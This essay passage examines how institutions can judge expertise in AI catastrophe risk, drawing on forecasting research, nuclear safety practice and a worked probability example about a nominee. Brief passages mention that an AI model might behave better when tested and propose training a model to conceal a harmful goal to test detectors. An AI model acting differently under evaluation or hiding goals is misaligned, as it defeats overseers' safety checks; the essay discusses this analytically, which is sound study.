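Outsiders can check whether a person's probabilities are consistent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 has made a mistake, whatever the true risk is. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) cites recent evidence that people whose forecasts are more consistent tend to be more accurate. But consistency alone doesn't establish expertise, since a consistent set of beliefs can be entirely false.

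A result that other researchers have reproduced is much better evidence of expertise, because charm and confidence don't make an experiment work in another laboratory. But the people who confer expert status have few such results to go on. Navaie found no independent check of the central claim in any of the ten alignment papers he sampled.

Surviving hostile review is weaker evidence of being right than it seems. Open Philanthropy commissioned outside experts to criticise its reports on the future of AI, including machine learning researchers for Ajeya Cotra's forecast and economists for a report on explosive growth. Karnofsky thought the main argument had survived and believed it more strongly afterwards, yet Cotra's forecast now looks much too slow. The reviewers may still have done their job well, since a reviewer can find an argument careful and important without believing its conclusion.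 Sarma and colleagues add that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce such models' results or find errors in their code.

Those who confer expert status can also look for people who withdraw claims they find to be wrong. Sarma and colleagues call it healthy that Daniel Kokotajlo and others pushed back their predicted dates for AGI in 2025. Such revisions are some evidence of competence, since people have to notice an error before they can admit it, but not strong evidence, since people who make more errors also have more to admit.

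### Experts on accidents that hardly ever happen

Governments recognise experts on severe nuclear accidents, although only a few such accidents have occurred, most famously at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. These experts can also learn from smaller failures. Pumps, valves and backup generators fail often enough for engineers to measure the rates and combine them to estimate the chance that a whole safety system will fail. If a pump fails one time in 100 and so does its backup, both will fail one time in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. At Fukushima the failures were not independent, because one tsunami disabled most of the backup generators, which shows that recognised experts can overlook a shared cause even in a mature field.

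Nuclear experts also have to meet demanding standards of evidence. According to Navaie, regulators require several layers of protection, continuous auditing of the assumptions behind a safety case, and an explicit analysis of uncertainty instead of a single best estimate. Individuals can lose their standing too. Reactor operators in the United States need a licence, and to keep it they must pass regular retests, partly on a simulator that can reproduce accidents they have never experienced.

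The people who confer expert status in AI risk could copy some of this. For example, they could train a model to conceal a harmful goal and see which candidates find it. Someone who succeeded repeatedly would deserve to be called an expert on detecting such goals, even though no AI catastrophe had happened.

The comparison fails for the probability of the catastrophe itself. Navaie points out that alignment researchers lack the data on failure rates, the well-defined ways of failing and the stable conditions that engineers rely on to set numerical safety targets. Engineers can expect a new valve to fail in much the same ways as last year's, but a new AI model may have new abilities. Nobody has a complete list of what would have to go wrong before people lost control of AI.

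Unlike a reactor valve, an advanced AI model might behave better when it is being tested. If a dangerous model is as likely to pass a safety test as a safe one, passing is no evidence that a model is safe. Nuclear engineers can therefore learn a lot about the risk of meltdowns from years of uneventful operation, but AI researchers may learn much less about the risk of catastrophe from years in which models appear safe.

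### Whether forecasting skill carries over to catastrophe

Perhaps people who are good at working out the truth in one field are good at it in others. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) half-seriously suggests choosing which economists to believe by finding those who accepted an unpopular theory about the first settlement of the Americas before most people knew it was probably right. The idea has some appeal, but the three Turing laureates all made the same unpopular and correct bet on neural networks, and they now disagree about extinction.

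Forecasting skill seems to last within the kinds of questions that forecasters usually answer. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, cite a growing body of research in which accurate forecasters tended to stay accurate, and they studied how to identify such people in a geopolitical tournament. Finding them may not require a tournament. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a paper led by Mark Himmelstein, presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy on a wide variety of questions, and a panel could give such a test to its applicants.

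The best evidence on whether forecasting skill extends to catastrophe comes from the 2022 tournament, where participants' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their beliefs about long-run risk. If skill helped people estimate these risks, the most accurate participants should have leaned towards the right answer, whatever it is. Perhaps the evidence about catastrophe is so thin that skill makes no difference, though accuracy was scored on only a few questions about a mixture of subjects.

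More of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions come due in 2030, but the answer to one of them depends on the opinion of a recognised expert. The question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

Some researchers have tried to score forecasts whose outcomes can never be checked. One method, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some people to this method and others to ordinary scoring against real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group that had neither incentive. The method works if thinking harder about the question is the best way to predict what other careful people will say.

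Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers, on the assumption that thinking harder about the question helps them do so. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this holds for extinction, because there is little evidence to think about and forecasters can now start from the medians that the 2022 tournament published. A popular mistake would then score well, so reciprocal scoring can identify people who understand what other forecasters believe without showing that those beliefs are right.

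Consulting more experts may not help either. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors in a large set of expert forecasts appeared to be very "fat-tailed", with enormous errors much more common than in a bell curve. With such errors, adding one more expert can shift the average by more than all the previous ones did, and the average may never stabilize.

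Good short-run forecasts are a reason to listen to someone about next year's models, but only a slight reason to accept their estimate of the chance of extinction. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding whether forecasting skill or knowledge of AI matters more here, so an official choosing a panel would be wise to look for both.

### When recognition carries information

Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophe. Recognition as an expert can still reflect more than popularity, but only if the people who confer it test for something that competent people are more likely to have. They can test knowledge of today's models, short-run forecasting and the quality of an argument. Because the accuracy of an extinction estimate can barely be tested, a title that seems to certify one certifies at most the knowledge and reasoning behind it.

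A famous person has to be able to fail the test. The judges should also examine the candidate's work themselves and know the subject people will rely on the candidate for.

It is a good sign when a conferrer recognises people who disagree with one another. A fellowship whose 50 fellows all expect catastrophe may have selected them for that belief, or for dismissing it if they all do. The International AI Safety Report looks better in this respect, since its writers include Kapoor. But disagreement alone is not enough, because television producers also book guests who disagree.

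Whoever confers expert status must also be able to refuse or withdraw it, and must sometimes do so. Suppose a professional register has 100 members, 60 of them competent, and admits no one new. If it removes 20% of its incompetent members every year and mistakenly removes 2% of the competent ones, about 81% of the remaining members will be competent after five years.

Institutions often refuse to confer expert status in AI risk. The UN, for example, turned away more than 98% of the applicants for its panel. It is much harder to find cases where an institution withdrew that status for incompetence. TIME replaces many names on its list every year, but mainly to feature new people, and prize committees do not take back a prize because the winner later makes a bad forecast. When advisers serve fixed terms, a government can avoid a public quarrel by declining to reappoint an adviser instead of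 dismissing them.

Whoever gives someone the title of expert can fairly withdraw it if that person misreports evidence, hides a financial interest or keeps repeating a claim after others have refuted it. An estimate of extinction risk is not a fair reason to withdraw the title when nobody can check the estimate.

### One nominee, all the checks

Suppose a ministry needs someone to judge how AI models are likely to misbehave over the next few years, and a colleague nominates Clara. The official in charge guesses that 10% of people with similar jobs are competent to do this, so the odds that Clara is competent start at 1:9. She has a research prize, a seat on a national panel, a fellowship and a place on a magazine's list. If each honour has a likelihood ratio of 3 and all four are independent, they multiply the odds by 81, to 81:9, or a 90% chance that she is competent.

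The official then looks up how she got the four honours. The prize committee read her research on how models behave in tests, which is the right subject. The panel chose her because of the prize, according to its announcement. The fellowship then took its names from the panel, and the magazine took its names from the fellowship. The last three honours therefore add no further evidence, and her chance falls to 25%.

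The foundation that pays Clara's salary also funded the fellowship but had no part in the prize. She owns no shares in AI companies. Finally, the official finds 40 dated forecasts in which she did better than most people who answered the same questions, and gives this record a ratio of 2.

| What the official counts | Odds multiplied by | Chance that Clara is competent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 10% |
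| Four honours, as if independent | 81 | 90% |
| The prize alone, since the other three copied it | 3 | 25% |
| The prize and her scored forecasts | 6 | 40% |

The 40% estimate is better justified than the 90%, but it still depends on guesses. If only 1% of people in such jobs are competent, Clara's chance of being competent falls to 6% on the same evidence. The prize committee may also have honoured her partly because of her forecasts, in which case the official has counted some of the evidence twice.

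A CV also leaves out rejections. Suppose three other committees had independently considered Clara and turned her down, and that each picks 30% of competent candidates and 10% of the rest. The chance that she is competent would fall from 40% to 24%, and the official would probably never find out about the rejections.

The figure also applies only to the question the ministry asked. If the ministry later asks for the probability of human extinction, the prize and the forecasts might each justify a ratio of only 1.1, which together would raise a starting chance of 10% to about 12%. That starting chance assumes that one in ten such people can estimate the probability at all, and perhaps nobody can.

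The numbers also don't measure honesty, or what Clara would add to a panel that already has three people with her training. They do allow a fairer comparison with less famous candidates. Someone with no honours, but with forecasts as good as Clara's and one important result that another laboratory has reproduced (a ratio of 3, say), would also have a 40% chance of being competent. But an official who read only the two CVs would almost certainly choose Clara.
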